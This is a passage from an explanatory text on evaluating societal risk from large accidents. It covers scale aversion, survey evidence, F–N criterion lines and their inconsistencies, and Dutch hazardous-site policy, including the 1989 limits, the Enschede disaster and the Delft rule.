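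Aversion to large accidents can conflict with equalizing risk even when only two people are involved. Suppose a gas leak has poisoned two workers, each of whom has a 20% chance of dying, and there is one dose of antidote. Giving one worker the full dose would save that worker for certain and leave the other at 20%, while giving each half would reduce both risks to 10%. Expected deaths are 0.2 either way. If one worker gets the full dose, the two cannot both die. If they share it and their chances of survival are independent, there is a 1% chance that both die and an 18% chance that exactly one does. With α = 2, which squares the number of deaths in each outcome, the full dose scores 0.2 and the shared dose scores 0.18 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.22. A scale-averse doctor would therefore give one worker the whole dose, and a doctor who cares about equal risk would divide it.

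If two people's fates are independent, the chance that both die is the product of their individual risks. When the sum of those risks is fixed, making them more equal raises that chance, which is highest when the risks are equal.

Keeney's result depends on assuming that the workers' deaths are independent. The doctor could instead toss a coin to decide who gets the full dose. Before the toss, each worker has a 10% chance of dying, but both cannot die. The toss therefore equalizes the risk and avoids joint deaths, but only because it spares one worker by exposing the other. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the remaining difficulty with an older example from the economist Peter Diamond, in which two people's lives may depend on a coin toss.

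| What the coin decides | Risk to each person | Chance that both die | Does one person survive the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether both live or both die | 50% and 50% | 50% | Never |
| Which of the two dies | 50% and 50% | 0 | Always |
| Nothing: the second person dies regardless | 0 and 100% | 0 | Always |

Each row has one expected death, so a cost-benefit analysis that multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life treats the three rows as equally bad. People who want equal risks object to the last row, and scale-averse people object to the first. But someone who dislikes unequal outcomes, in which one person lives while another dies, prefers the first row to both of the others.

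A welfare measure based only on each person's own prospects cannot distinguish the first row from the second, because both people face a 50% risk in each. To rank them, the measure has to take into account how people's fates combine. Rheinberger and Treich explain that the value of a policy can then depend on the welfare of people it does not affect, and that the measure can count against an option that everyone concerned would prefer beforehand. Some economists accept these consequences and have replied to the objections, but scale aversion is more than a small adjustment to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

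In the first experiment on Keeney's conflict, most respondents chose to avoid the risk of catastrophe. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked people to choose between two risks to a group. In the version with 100 people, either one unidentified person dies for certain or each person has an independent 1 in 100 chance of dying. The shared risk gives a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 respondents, 100 chose the certain death. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people a similar question in 1988, 42 chose the shared risk.

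Keller and Sarin also asked how a health officer should distribute a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders exposed to a fatal disease. Giving everyone the same dose would leave each with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Expected deaths are 10 under both plans, and 52 of the 53 respondents chose equal doses. In their review, Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence that people accept catastrophe, since equal doses produce the wider spread of possible death tolls. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, too small a difference for anyone to have chosen on that basis. The respondents' judgements of which plan was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so the answers are evidence about fairness and only very weak evidence about large accidents.

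### Accidents as signals

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, saw no sufficient justification for weighting accidents by any function of the number of deaths, whatever the exponent, and rejected the approach. One of their reasons was that people treat an accident as a signal of how likely and how serious further ones may be, and society's reaction depends heavily on that signal. The public learns little from a coach crash that kills 30 people on a bad road. An accident at a new kind of plant may convince people that its safety systems do not work, even if it kills nobody.

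The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, so its weight under n^α is zero for any α above 0. But it changed nuclear regulation and public opinion for decades. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had a similar effect far from Japan. Huang and colleagues found in a 2013 study that people living near a nuclear plant in China judged the risk of an accident there to be much higher, and less acceptable, after Fukushima than before.

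A defender of the weight n^α could reply that a regulator needs a rule it can apply in advance, and that nobody can predict what an accident will come to signify. Slovic and colleagues' objection is still serious for anyone who justifies a high exponent by lost trust or public outrage, because the number of deaths measures those harms badly. Public alarm may also save lives later when an accident reveals that a technology is more dangerous than experts had believed.

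### What people choose in surveys

Surveys have mostly failed to confirm the assumption, common among nuclear engineers in the 1970s, that the public was scale-averse. The review by Rheinberger and Treich lists 19 results from experiments on choices about other people's lives. By their classification, 13 show acceptance of catastrophe, three show aversion and three are mixed. The choices are hypothetical, and respondents usually consider them in isolation, without mention of costs. The 19 results also differ too much in what they measure for the count to support a conclusion.

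The best-known of these experiments is from 1981, when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the options in terms of deaths, 78% preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to 400 certain deaths. When they described the same options in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred to save 200 people for certain. In 2001 James Druckman gave people both descriptions together, and 43% chose the certain option. The problem involves only one epidemic, so the results show how wording affects people's willingness to gamble, but almost nothing about whether one large accident is worse than many small ones.

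Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose the single-death accidents, even though making the large accidents less frequent would have reduced expected deaths by 10%.

The most thorough work of this kind began after a fire at King's Cross Underground station in London killed 31 people in 1987. London Underground expected about half of its passengers' deaths to occur in accidents with ten or more victims, so it mattered a good deal whether preventing these deaths should be valued more highly than preventing others. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) reports the results of 30 discussion groups held in early 1994 with people who used both the Underground and cars. Of the 222 people who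 answered after the discussions, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% disagreed.

The 67% who disagreed with the statement would include people who thought one large accident and many separate ones equally bad, although Rheinberger and Treich read the figure as the share who thought separate accidents were worse. Answers to the next question showed that many people thought the two equally bad. Offered two safety programmes that would prevent the same number of deaths over 25 years, 31% considered them equally good, 46% preferred to prevent small accidents and 23% preferred to prevent large ones.

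The researchers then asked everyone with a preference how far the number of small accidents prevented would have to change before the two programmes seemed equally good. On average, respondents valued preventing a death in a large accident at 0.98 times the value of preventing one in a small accident. The researchers later decided that a plain average of ratios was misleading. If half of a group values preventing a death in a large accident twice as highly as in a small one, and the other half does the reverse, the average ratio is 1.25 whichever type of accident is the numerator. A revised method, which Jones-Lee and Spackman describe, gives a ratio of 0.79. For an accident with 25 to 30 deaths, this corresponds to an α of about 0.93.

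That figure may understate how much people care about large accidents. In the discussions, some respondents doubted that money could do much to prevent accidents with such unusual and unpredictable causes. They rejected the assumption that both programmes would save the same number of lives, which is different from thinking that deaths in large accidents matter less.

The study also compared the Underground with the roads. Jones-Lee and Loomes originally found that people placed a considerably higher value on preventing Underground deaths than road deaths. They attributed the whole difference to control, voluntariness and responsibility, and none of it to large accidents. For small accidents, people valued preventing an Underground death 1.51 times as highly as preventing a road death. The revised method reduced this ratio to 1.16, removing most of the premium.

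In a national study of 130 people in late 1998, only 20% saw the possibility of large accidents as a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Two trains then collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people. The researchers repeated the study in 2000 with 150 people from the London commuter area, including more regular rail users. The share who would put rail first because of large accidents rose only to 23%. The value of preventing a rail death, relative to a road death, rose more, from 0.83 to 1.00, and was 1.16 among people who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train. Because the samples differed, the crash may not account for all of the increase.

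In 2003 the rail industry abandoned its separate value for large accidents and adopted the road figure throughout. It then commissioned a much bigger survey, described in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010). In 2006, interviewers questioned 1,033 people at home, and another 1,957 answered online. Each respondent compared programmes that would prevent ten deaths from different causes. This time, respondents placed a slightly higher value on preventing a death in a large accident. The value was 1.18 times as high for a large collision caused by a signal failure as for a train accident that kills one adult passenger, and 1.11 times as high for a large tunnel fire. If the large accident kills ten people, a ratio of 1.18 corresponds to an α of 1.07.

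The victim's own behaviour made far more difference. Preventing the death of a drunk passenger who falls from a platform was valued at 0.33, and preventing that of an adult trespasser taking a short cut at 0.41. Across the British results, any premium for accident size is small, and in some groups it is negative. These results are not fully independent, because the economist Michael Jones-Lee worked on all of them.

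Christoph Rheinberger, who co-wrote the review, estimated the exponent directly in 2010. Respondents chose between road-safety policies that differed in the frequency of accidents and the number of deaths, and their choices implied an α of 0.84. At that value, an accident with 100 deaths weighs as much as 48 single deaths. But the policies involved only one to six deaths a year, so this example extrapolates well beyond the data. In a separate part of the work, with hypothetical accidents of up to 100 deaths, most people's answers also implied an α below 1. Abrahamsson and Johansson had obtained the same result in 2006 with accidents of up to 1,000 deaths.

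The kind of accident may matter as much as its size. Itaoka and colleagues asked people in 2006 what they would pay to reduce the risks of generating electricity, including nuclear accidents that kill thousands. Respondents focused more on the number of deaths than on the likelihood of an accident, which the researchers interpreted as scale aversion. But nuclear accidents are also rare and outside the control of potential victims, whereas drivers have some control over their risk on the road. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of a large death toll from people's feelings about nuclear power.

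Psychologists have found that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total rises, which they call psychophysical numbing. An exponent below 1 may reflect this numbing rather than a considered judgement. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues showed in 1997 that respondents placed less importance on saving a fixed number of lives when more lives were at risk. If numbing explains the surveys, regulators have little reason to adopt the public's exponent, because few people would say on reflection that the thousandth death matters less than the first. The Underground and rail surveys are less open to this objection, because respondents compared equal numbers of deaths and had only to decide whether it mattered that the deaths occurred in one accident.

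### Why officials and the public may differ

The clearest sign of scale aversion in the review comes from interviews that Hubert and colleagues held in 1991 with 22 senior French administrators responsible for local safety. The interviewers asked what probability of an accident with 100 deaths would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident with 10 deaths, and repeated the question for 1,000 deaths. Someone who counts every death equally would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, because each option then has one expected death. A scale-averse person would give lower probabilities. The administrators' answers showed strong scale aversion, but Rheinberger and Treich advise caution because the sample was small and the administrators may have been thinking of the constraints of their jobs.

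In 2012, Carlsson and colleagues asked members of the public and public administrators the same questions about Swedish traffic safety. The public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each. Among the administrators, about 40% preferred to prevent large accidents, about 40% preferred to prevent small ones, and 20% had no preference. The administrators were less opposed than the public to prioritizing large accidents, but as a group they were not scale-averse.

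Some of the difference may arise because officials know things that the public does not. They have to organise the rescue, find homes for survivors and keep hospitals open, so they see consequences that a question about the number of deaths leaves out. They also have more to fear from a disaster, since a single accident with 100 deaths may lead to an inquiry and resignations, while 100 separate deaths attract little attention. Scale aversion that comes from this fear protects officials to the detriment of people who die in separate accidents. The experiments do not show whether knowledge or fear has more influence. The public may also assign blame differently. Rheinberger's respondents said that a planner should answer for many small accidents, and tended to regard rare large ones as chance events.

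In a review for HSE that Chilton and colleagues included in their report, the economist Michael Spackman suggested that people's answers depend on whether they respond as passengers or as citizens. Passengers are concerned with their own chance of being killed, which is the same whether or not others die with them, while citizens may care about the size of accidents because they are thinking about the country as a whole. This would explain why surveys of travellers find so little scale aversion, but the one British study that Jones-Lee and Spackman cite on the point does not support it. In that study, groups of ordinary citizens who discussed rail safety in 2006 saw no reason to prioritise preventing major accidents over preventing everyday ones.

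Officials may have credited the public with a preference that most people do not express when asked. In 1975, the NRC wrote that the public appeared to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare and severe ones. Regulators could see that the public reacted far more strongly to disasters than to everyday deaths, and could naturally have concluded that people wanted more money spent on preventing disasters. But a strong reaction to a disaster may come from what it reveals about a danger, or from anger at those responsible, and neither implies that people would accept a larger number of separate deaths to prevent it.

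## What a criterion line says and where it contradicts itself

The surveys give regulators no agreed exponent for weighing large accidents, but regulators still have to decide whether a chemical plant may operate. Many of them draw a limit on the F–N diagram itself and treat a hazard as intolerable if any part of its curve lies above the limit. Analysts call this limit a criterion line. Its usual form is

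F(N) ≤ C / N^α for every number of deaths N

C is the base point, the highest frequency the line allows for accidents with at least one death. The exponent α sets the slope. If C is 0.01 a year, accidents with 100 or more deaths may happen at most once in 10,000 years when α is 1, and at most once in a million years when α is 2. On logarithmic scales both limits are straight lines, with slopes of −1 and −2. Jongejan notes that most lines in use have slopes in this range.

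A regulator can add a horizontal cut-off that caps the frequency of fatal accidents of any size, and a vertical one that rules out accidents above a certain number of deaths, however rare. Some lines just end, for example at 1,000 deaths. Such a line still limits the combined frequency of larger accidents, because F(1,000) includes them, but an accident with a million deaths counts the same as one with 1,000.

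A steeper line can be more lenient than a shallower one for accidents with few deaths. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, lists limits from several industries. For road tunnels, Italy's upper limit on the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths is 0.1/N, and Denmark's is 0.4/N². The two lines cross at four deaths. The Danish limit is four times as lenient as the Italian one for accidents with at least one death, but 25 times as strict for accidents with 100 or more.

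The slope also determines which accidents matter most in deciding whether a hazard passes. To find the lowest base point at which a hazard would pass, an analyst multiplies each F(N) by N^α and takes the largest result. The products for the invented chemical plant are as follows.

| Deaths, N | F(N) per year | N × F(N) | N² × F(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
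| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.00005 | 0.0025 | 0.125 |
| 200 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

With a slope of −1, the base point must be at least 0.005 for the plant to meet the criterion. The frequency of all fatal accidents, most of which are burst pipes, determines this minimum. With a slope of −2, the minimum is 0.4 because of the night-time gas cloud.

### Why analysts call one slope neutral and the other averse

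The labels "neutral" and "averse" come from hazards that can cause only one size of accident. A line with slope −1 allows C accidents a year from a hazard that always kills one person, and C/100 a year from a hazard that always kills 100. Both hazards have C expected deaths a year, so the line appears neutral between large and small accidents. A line with slope −2 allows only C/10,000 accidents a year from the hazard that kills 100. That hazard's expected deaths fall to C/100 a year, so the line appears averse to large accidents. For these hazards, a slope of −α has the same effect as giving each accident that kills n people the weight n^α.

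Most hazards can cause accidents of many sizes, and for them the labels no longer fit. Suppose a hazard's curve lies along the criterion line all the way from one death to a largest accident with M deaths. Expected deaths are the sum of F(N) over every N, which for a slope of −1 is

C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) ≈ C × (ln M + 0.577)

and for a slope of −2 is

C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/M²) < C × π²/6 ≈ 1.645 C

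The first sum grows with the logarithm of the largest accident, M. Each tenfold increase in M raises expected deaths by about 2.3 C, without limit. The second sum stays below 1.645 C however large M becomes.

| Largest accident, M | Expected deaths per year, slope −1 | Expected deaths per year, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 C | 1.00 C |
| 10 | 2.93 C | 1.55 C |
| 100 | 5.19 C | 1.63 C |
| 1,000 | 7.49 C | 1.64 C |
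| 1,000,000 | 14.39 C | 1.64 C |

The engineering consultant Niels Peter Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, illustrates the problem with a slope of −1 and a base point of 0.01. If every accident kills the same number of people, a hazard that just meets the limit has 0.01 expected deaths a year. A hazard whose curve touches the line at every whole number up to 1,000 also just meets the limit, but has 0.075. The line can even rank hazards in the wrong order. A hazard that kills 100 people with a frequency of 0.00011 a year fails with 0.011 expected deaths, while the hazard with 0.075, about seven times as many, passes.

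A slope of −1 is therefore neutral only between hazards that each cause one size of accident, and otherwise favours hazards whose accidents vary in size. A steeper line has the same bias. If a regulator squares the number of deaths in each accident to match a slope of −2, a hazard on the line with one accident size scores C, while a hazard that follows the line up to 1,000 deaths scores about 13 C.

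Spouge and Skjong used the first sum in reverse to set a base point for passenger ferries. They wanted a ferry's expected deaths to be proportional to its revenue, and used as their benchmark the world's airlines, which had 0.73 deaths per billion dollars of passenger revenue in 2012. A ferry with 1,000 passengers earns about $50 million a year from tickets, which corresponds to 0.037 deaths. Dividing this by 7.5, the sum of 1/N for N from 1 to 1,000, gives a base point of about 0.005 a year. They set the limit of tolerability ten times higher, at 0.05/N. The division assumes that a ferry's curve follows the criterion line along its whole length. If a ferry could have only one size of accident, the limit would be 7.5 times as strict as the benchmark implies.

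### Two tolerable systems that fail together

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that these limits can give unreasonable and, more seriously, inconsistent verdicts. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the proof. It measures how intolerable a hazard is by v, the largest value across all N of the hazard's F(N) divided by the frequency the line allows. The hazard passes if v is below 1, is just tolerable if v is exactly 1, and fails if v is above 1.

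If two systems are each just tolerable, then under a consistent criterion the two together must also be just tolerable, because putting them on one graph doesn't change the accidents. Evans and Verlander tested this with a limit of 1/N. The first system has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, and the second has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100.

| | Frequency of 10 or more deaths | Frequency of 100 or more deaths | v under the limit 1/N | v under the limit 2/N |
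|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second system | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

Each system has one expected death a year and is just tolerable. Together they reach 1.1 times the original limit, because accidents that kill 100 also count as accidents that kill at least 10. Holding two systems to a limit meant for one may seem unfair, so the regulator could double the limit to 2/N. The pair then passes, at 0.55 times the new limit. Consistency requires the pair to be exactly at the limit, and neither limit gives that result.

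The doubled limit fails because the two systems reach their own limits at different numbers of deaths. The first uses its whole allowance at 10 deaths and none of it at 100, while the second uses only a tenth of its allowance at 10 and all of it at 100. Much of the combined allowance is therefore unused at both sizes. The pair would be exactly at the doubled limit only if both systems came closest to their own limits at the same number of deaths.

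Because of the unused allowance, two systems that are each clearly over the limit can be tolerable when combined. If both systems had accidents 80% more often, each would have a v of 1.8 and fail on its own. Together, they would have 0.198 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, just below the 0.2 that the doubled limit allows.

The underlying fault is that v depends only on the worst point of the curve. Evans and Verlander describe this as a minimax rule, since a regulator choosing between hazards would pick the one with the smallest maximum. The rule takes no account of anything that happens below the limit. Under a limit of 0.005/N, the chemical plant is just tolerable because F(1) is at the limit. Its operator could let gas clouds, tank explosions and tanker fires become more frequent until they too reached the limit, as long as pipe bursts fell by enough to keep F(1) the same. Expected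 deaths would rise from 0.0119 to 0.0196 a year, but v would still be 1.

### Splitting, merging and swapping

Because a verdict depends on which accidents are plotted on the same graph, it also depends on which company owns which activities. Jongejan recounts Evans and Verlander's finding that moving activities between two airlines can change whether they pass. Suppose the first system in their example is an airline with only small aircraft, and the second is an airline with only large ones. Each just meets a limit of 1/N. If each airline then gives half its fleet to the other and nothing else changes, each has 0.05 accidents a year that kill 10 people and 0.005 that kill 100. Both now have a v of 0.55, so they count as much more tolerable under the criterion, even though the same aircraft crash as often as before and kill the same number of passengers.

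A single company can gain in a similar way by splitting up. If every company faces the same limit, a plant whose curve is twice as high as the limit can divide its tanks between two companies, each with half the accidents, and both will pass. Jongejan explains that Dutch rules once discouraged this because the new companies would be neighbours, and the individual risk one imposed on the other would almost certainly have forced one to close. The Netherlands dropped that provision in 2004.

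The same incentive could affect the design of fleets at sea. Spouge and Skjong point out that a single limit for all passenger ships is too strict for large ships and too lenient for small ones, so operators might replace a large ship with several small ones and increase the total risk. They therefore propose limits that rise with the number of passengers, from 0.016/N for a cruise ship with 270 passengers to 0.18/N for one with 4,622. These limits remove most of the incentive to replace a large ship with smaller ones, but they don't remove the inconsistency in Evans and Verlander's example, which remains even when the limit doubles along with the activity.

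Roads and railways have no natural unit, so a regulator must choose the length that a limit applies to. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes for hazardous materials, under a limit of 0.01/N² per kilometre per year. On one route, every kilometre just meets the limit. On the other, one kilometre has five times the permitted risk and the rest have a low risk. A regulator who checks each kilometre separately approves the first route and rejects the second, though the second has fewer accidents of every size. If its other 24 kilometres run at a tenth of the limit, its curve is about 30% as high as the first route's.

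People living beside the dangerous kilometre could reasonably object that a total for the whole route does not protect them. Jongejan answers that limits on individual risk are meant to ensure fairness between people, while limits on societal risk should balance the harm from accidents against the cost of preventing them. On that view, a country should set one national limit on societal risk and divide it among routes according to where reducing risk is cheapest. Since those costs are hard to find, Jongejan suggests dividing the limit according to how much hazardous material each route carries, adjusted for how dangerous each substance is, and admits that this is a rough substitute.

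### Why a fixed line does not fit expected utility

Jongejan also found a contradiction within a single plant. Suppose a plant can have an accident with n₁ deaths, with probability p₁ a year, or a larger one with n₂ deaths, with probability p₂. A decision maker assigns each accident a disutility, U, a number for how bad it is, and judges the plant by its expected disutility:

p₁U(n₁) + p₂U(n₂)

The decision maker considers the plant just acceptable and draws a criterion line that the plant's curve just meets. The line must therefore allow a probability of p₁ + p₂ for accidents with at least n₁ deaths.

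Engineers then find a way to make the larger accident impossible. Under the same line, the smaller accident may now have a probability of p₁ + p₂ by itself, so a plant with that probability would again be just acceptable. For the decision maker to agree, the old and new plants must have the same expected disutility:

p₁U(n₁) + p₂U(n₂) = (p₁ + p₂)U(n₁)

Subtracting p₁U(n₁) from both sides and dividing by p₂ leaves U(n₂) = U(n₁). The line is therefore consistent with the decision maker's judgement only if the larger accident is no worse than the smaller one. Since n₁ and n₂ could be any numbers, a fixed line is consistent with expected utility only if all fatal accidents are equally bad, whatever their size. Hardly anyone holds that view, and it is especially odd for a regulator who chose a steep line out of concern about large accidents.

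Under the criterion line, a plant gets too little credit for eliminating a large accident, and the error grows with the decision maker's aversion to large accidents. In Jongejan's numerical example, the smaller accident kills 10 people with a probability of 0.01 and the larger kills 100 with a probability of 0.0001. If the plant eliminates the larger accident, the line allows the smaller one a probability of 0.0101. A decision maker who counts every death equally would accept 0.011, about 9% more. One who weights each accident by the square of its deaths would accept 0.02, almost twice as much.

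### The alternative and the case for keeping lines

Evans and Verlander recommended that regulators minimise expected disutility instead. It is calculated like the risk integral, with U(n) in place of n^α, so every accident affects it, including those far below any line. The expected disutilities of separate systems can also be added. If every death counts equally, the two systems in their example have one expected death each and two together, so the pair exactly meets a doubled limit. Swapping aircraft between two airlines cannot change their combined total.

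With this method, a scale-averse regulator can give an accident with n deaths a disutility of n², or choose a separate weight for each size, as Tim Bedford proposed in 2005, and the sums will still be consistent. But the regulator has to state the weights, and they can be very large. Høj starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death. If disutility grows with the square of the number of deaths, preventing an accident with 100 deaths is worth 70 billion francs, and preventing one with 1,000 deaths is worth 7 trillion. If it grows with the cube, preventing the 1,000-death accident is worth 7,000 trillion francs, more than 70 times the world's yearly economic output. Høj therefore prefers to estimate the wider damage from large accidents directly.

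Adding up disutilities assumes that the disutility of one accident does not depend on what other accidents happen. Jongejan notes that a decision maker's view of accidents with ten deaths may well depend on how many smaller accidents happen in the same year. This possibility weakens the argument that two just-tolerable systems must be just tolerable together. The contradiction in the airline example remains, because the country has exactly the same accidents before and after the swap.

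Despite this criticism, Jongejan concluded that criterion lines could still be a practical way to roughly balance risks against other interests. The arithmetic gives this some support. With a slope of −1 and no accident above 1,000 deaths, any hazard that just meets the line has between C and 7.5 C expected deaths a year. That is a wide range, but estimates for rare accidents can be at least as uncertain, as the review of the *Reactor Safety Study* showed. However, better data reduce uncertainty about frequencies but not the inconsistency, and a company can exploit the inconsistency by reorganising.

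How much this matters depends on what happens when a curve crosses the line. Spouge and Skjong, who cite Evans and Verlander, warn that limits on F–N curves tend to result in more deaths than choosing safety measures by cost and benefit alone. They advise regulators to treat the lines as guidelines. A ferry whose curve is above the line at 500 deaths would not automatically be unacceptable, but its designers would know to look for ways to prevent accidents of about that size. Each measure they found would still have to prevent enough deaths to justify its cost, and the criterion line plays no part in that calculation.

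## Dutch limits on mass-fatality accidents

The Netherlands has had a steep criterion line for hazardous sites since the 1980s, but its authorities may approve a site whose F–N curve lies above the line. The policy grew out of a shortage of land. In *Better science does not make decisions easier*, Ale (2014) explained that the country needed a general policy because housing and industry constantly encroach on each other. Jongejan traces the first Dutch rules on the siting of hazardous works to a disaster in 1807, when a ship carrying gunpowder exploded in Leiden and killed more than 150 people.

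### From gas tankers to a numerical limit

In 1975, plans to bring supertankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam started a public debate. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* reports that some people predicted gas-cloud explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb. Explosions at chemical plants in Flixborough, England, in 1974 and Beek, the Netherlands, in 1975 had done far more damage than engineers expected. The Dutch company DSM owned the Beek plant and part of the Flixborough plant.

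The government commissioned a trial calculation of the risks from six industrial installations near Rotterdam. Ale recalls that the installations' potential for disaster looked high even compared with that of Dutch floods, although everyone involved, including the companies, had tried to make the estimates realistic. The companies did not want this widely known, and the results for group risk stayed secret for about five years. By then the government had made calculating and publishing such risks compulsory.

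Liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) brought the same danger into residential areas, because filling stations stored it in tanks for use as motor fuel. In 1978 the research institute TNO began a national study of LPG. In its 1983 report, TNO gave expected deaths, individual risk and group risk, but left politicians to decide what was acceptable.

Officials also had to choose a way to display group risk. Ale explains that a simple plot of each accident's frequency against its deaths depended on how the analyst had divided the possible accidents into scenarios. For example, an accident that kills about 100 people might have a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. If an analyst splits it into ten variants with 95 to 105 deaths, each point on the plot drops to 1 in a million, though nothing about the plant has changed. The cumulative frequency of accidents with at least 95 deaths, F(95), is 1 in 100,000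 either way. Farmer had already used a cumulative curve for reactors, and Ale remarks that governments do not like to invent methods.

### Two limits with different legal force

In 1989 the government presented *Premises for Risk Management* to parliament. The document set limits on both individual risk and group risk, and Dutch policy for hazardous sites is still based on it.

The individual limit for new housing is 1 in a million per year, and experts have explained its origin in several ways. Jongejan notes that it is about 1% of the death rate in the age group least likely to die. He also cites research that traces it to an American cancer study, which proposed 1 in 10 million as a "negligible" risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency later relaxed this to 1 in a million. In 1972 a Dutch official, Buschmann, also arrived at 1 in 10 million. He multiplied the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance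 of coastal flooding that Parliament had accepted by the share of inhabitants he assumed such a flood would kill, about one in 1,000. Three years later a speaker at a safety congress in Amsterdam argued for 1 in a billion where people had not chosen the risk. The limit was therefore a political choice from a wide range of proposals.

For group risk, the government adopted the line

F(N) ≤ 0.001 / N² per year for each site

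The Dutch societal risk limit applies to accidents with ten or more deaths. According to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, officials developed it for LPG filling stations, later applied it to all sites covered by the European directive on major chemical accidents, and justified the limit line's slope of −2 by the public's aversion to large numbers of deaths. For transport routes, the corresponding line is 0.01/N² per kilometre, where N is the number of deaths.

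| Deaths, N | Highest frequency for one site | Frequency for 1,000 sites that all just meet the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 100 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10 million years | once in 10,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in a billion years | once in a million years |

The invented chemical plant would exceed the Dutch limit by a factor of 400. Its night-time gas cloud kills 200 people once in 100,000 years, and the limit allows such an accident at most once in 40 million years.

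The 1989 policy treated the line as a maximum. During the 1990s the government turned it into an orientation value (*oriëntatiewaarde*), which an authority may exceed if it can justify doing so. In a crowded country, a strict limit on group risk is much harder to enforce than a limit on individual risk, because group risk also depends on how many people are near the plant. Suppose a site just meets the line with an accident that kills 100 people once in 10 million years. If new construction doubles the number of people within reach, the accident kills 200, and its maximum allowed frequency falls to a quarter of what it was. The site would then exceed the limit by a factor of four, even though nothing at the site had changed. A binding line could therefore have stopped construction around many existing sites or forced the sites to close.

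### Enschede and the decree of 2004

On 13 May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential district of Enschede, in the eastern Netherlands. Jongejan counts 22 deaths; the usual figure is now 23, including four firefighters. People were outraged that such a dangerous business stood among houses. An official inquiry led by Marten Oosting found in 2001 that the company had stored more fireworks, and more powerful ones, than its permits allowed, and that the authorities had failed to enforce the rules. A risk calculation that assumed the permitted stock would therefore have missed most of the danger.

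The disaster led to stricter rules for fireworks in 2002, with fixed distances between depots and houses. It also gave the government a strong reason to put its general limits into law, which the government did in the External Safety Decree of 2004. The disaster did not change the formula for group risk.

The decree made the individual limit binding. A local authority had to refuse a permit for a new development or a change to a plant if houses, schools or hospitals would then lie inside the contour of 1 in a million per year. For group risk, the authority had to justify any excess over the orientation value and any increase below it, taking into account whether emergency services could cope and whether people nearby could escape. Court rulings gradually clarified what counted as a proper justification. A resident could therefore challenge a decision that ignored group risk, but showing that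 the risk exceeded the orientation value was not enough to win.

Once permits depended on calculated risk contours, differences between calculations became a legal problem. Estimates of the risk at a given place could differ by orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the engineer's judgement. The government responded by prescribing a single computer model that left little room for interpretation. Two analysts would now reach the same answer, but that answer could still be wrong, and they had less freedom to account for a site's unusual features.

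### The Delft rule

The official line judges each site separately, so it does not limit the number of deaths in the country as a whole. In 1995 the Delft engineer Han Vrijling, with W. van Hengel and R. J. Houben, proposed a rule in *A framework for risk evaluation* that starts from the national total for a whole activity, such as flying or the use of LPG:

E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ 100 × β

Here N is the number of people the activity kills in a year, E(N) is its average and σ(N) is its standard deviation. The factor k, usually 3, sets how heavily uncertainty in the yearly toll counts against the activity. The policy factor β depends on how voluntary the risk is and how much people benefit from it. It ranges from 0.01, for a risk imposed on people who don't benefit from it, to 100, for a voluntary activity such as mountaineering.

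The 100 on the right-hand side is specific to the Netherlands and depends on the size of its population. A rough calculation gives its order of magnitude. People at the safest age have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. In a population of 15 million, that rate would mean 1,500 deaths a year, or 75 for each of about 20 kinds of hazardous activity.

The standard deviation is what makes the rule harsh on large accidents. If an activity causes f accidents a year on average, independently of one another, and each kills n people, the average toll is f × n and the variance is f × n². The rule then becomes

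f × n + k × n × √f ≤ 100 × β

All the activities in the next table kill one person a year on average, and k is 3.

| Deaths per accident | Accidents per year | Standard deviation | E(N) + 3σ(N) | Smallest β that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 10.5 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 31 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 31.6 | 96 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 301 | 3.01 |

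The top and bottom rows have the same figures as the heaters and the depot in the town of 10,000. The depot's score is 75 times the heaters' score, although the expected deaths are equal.

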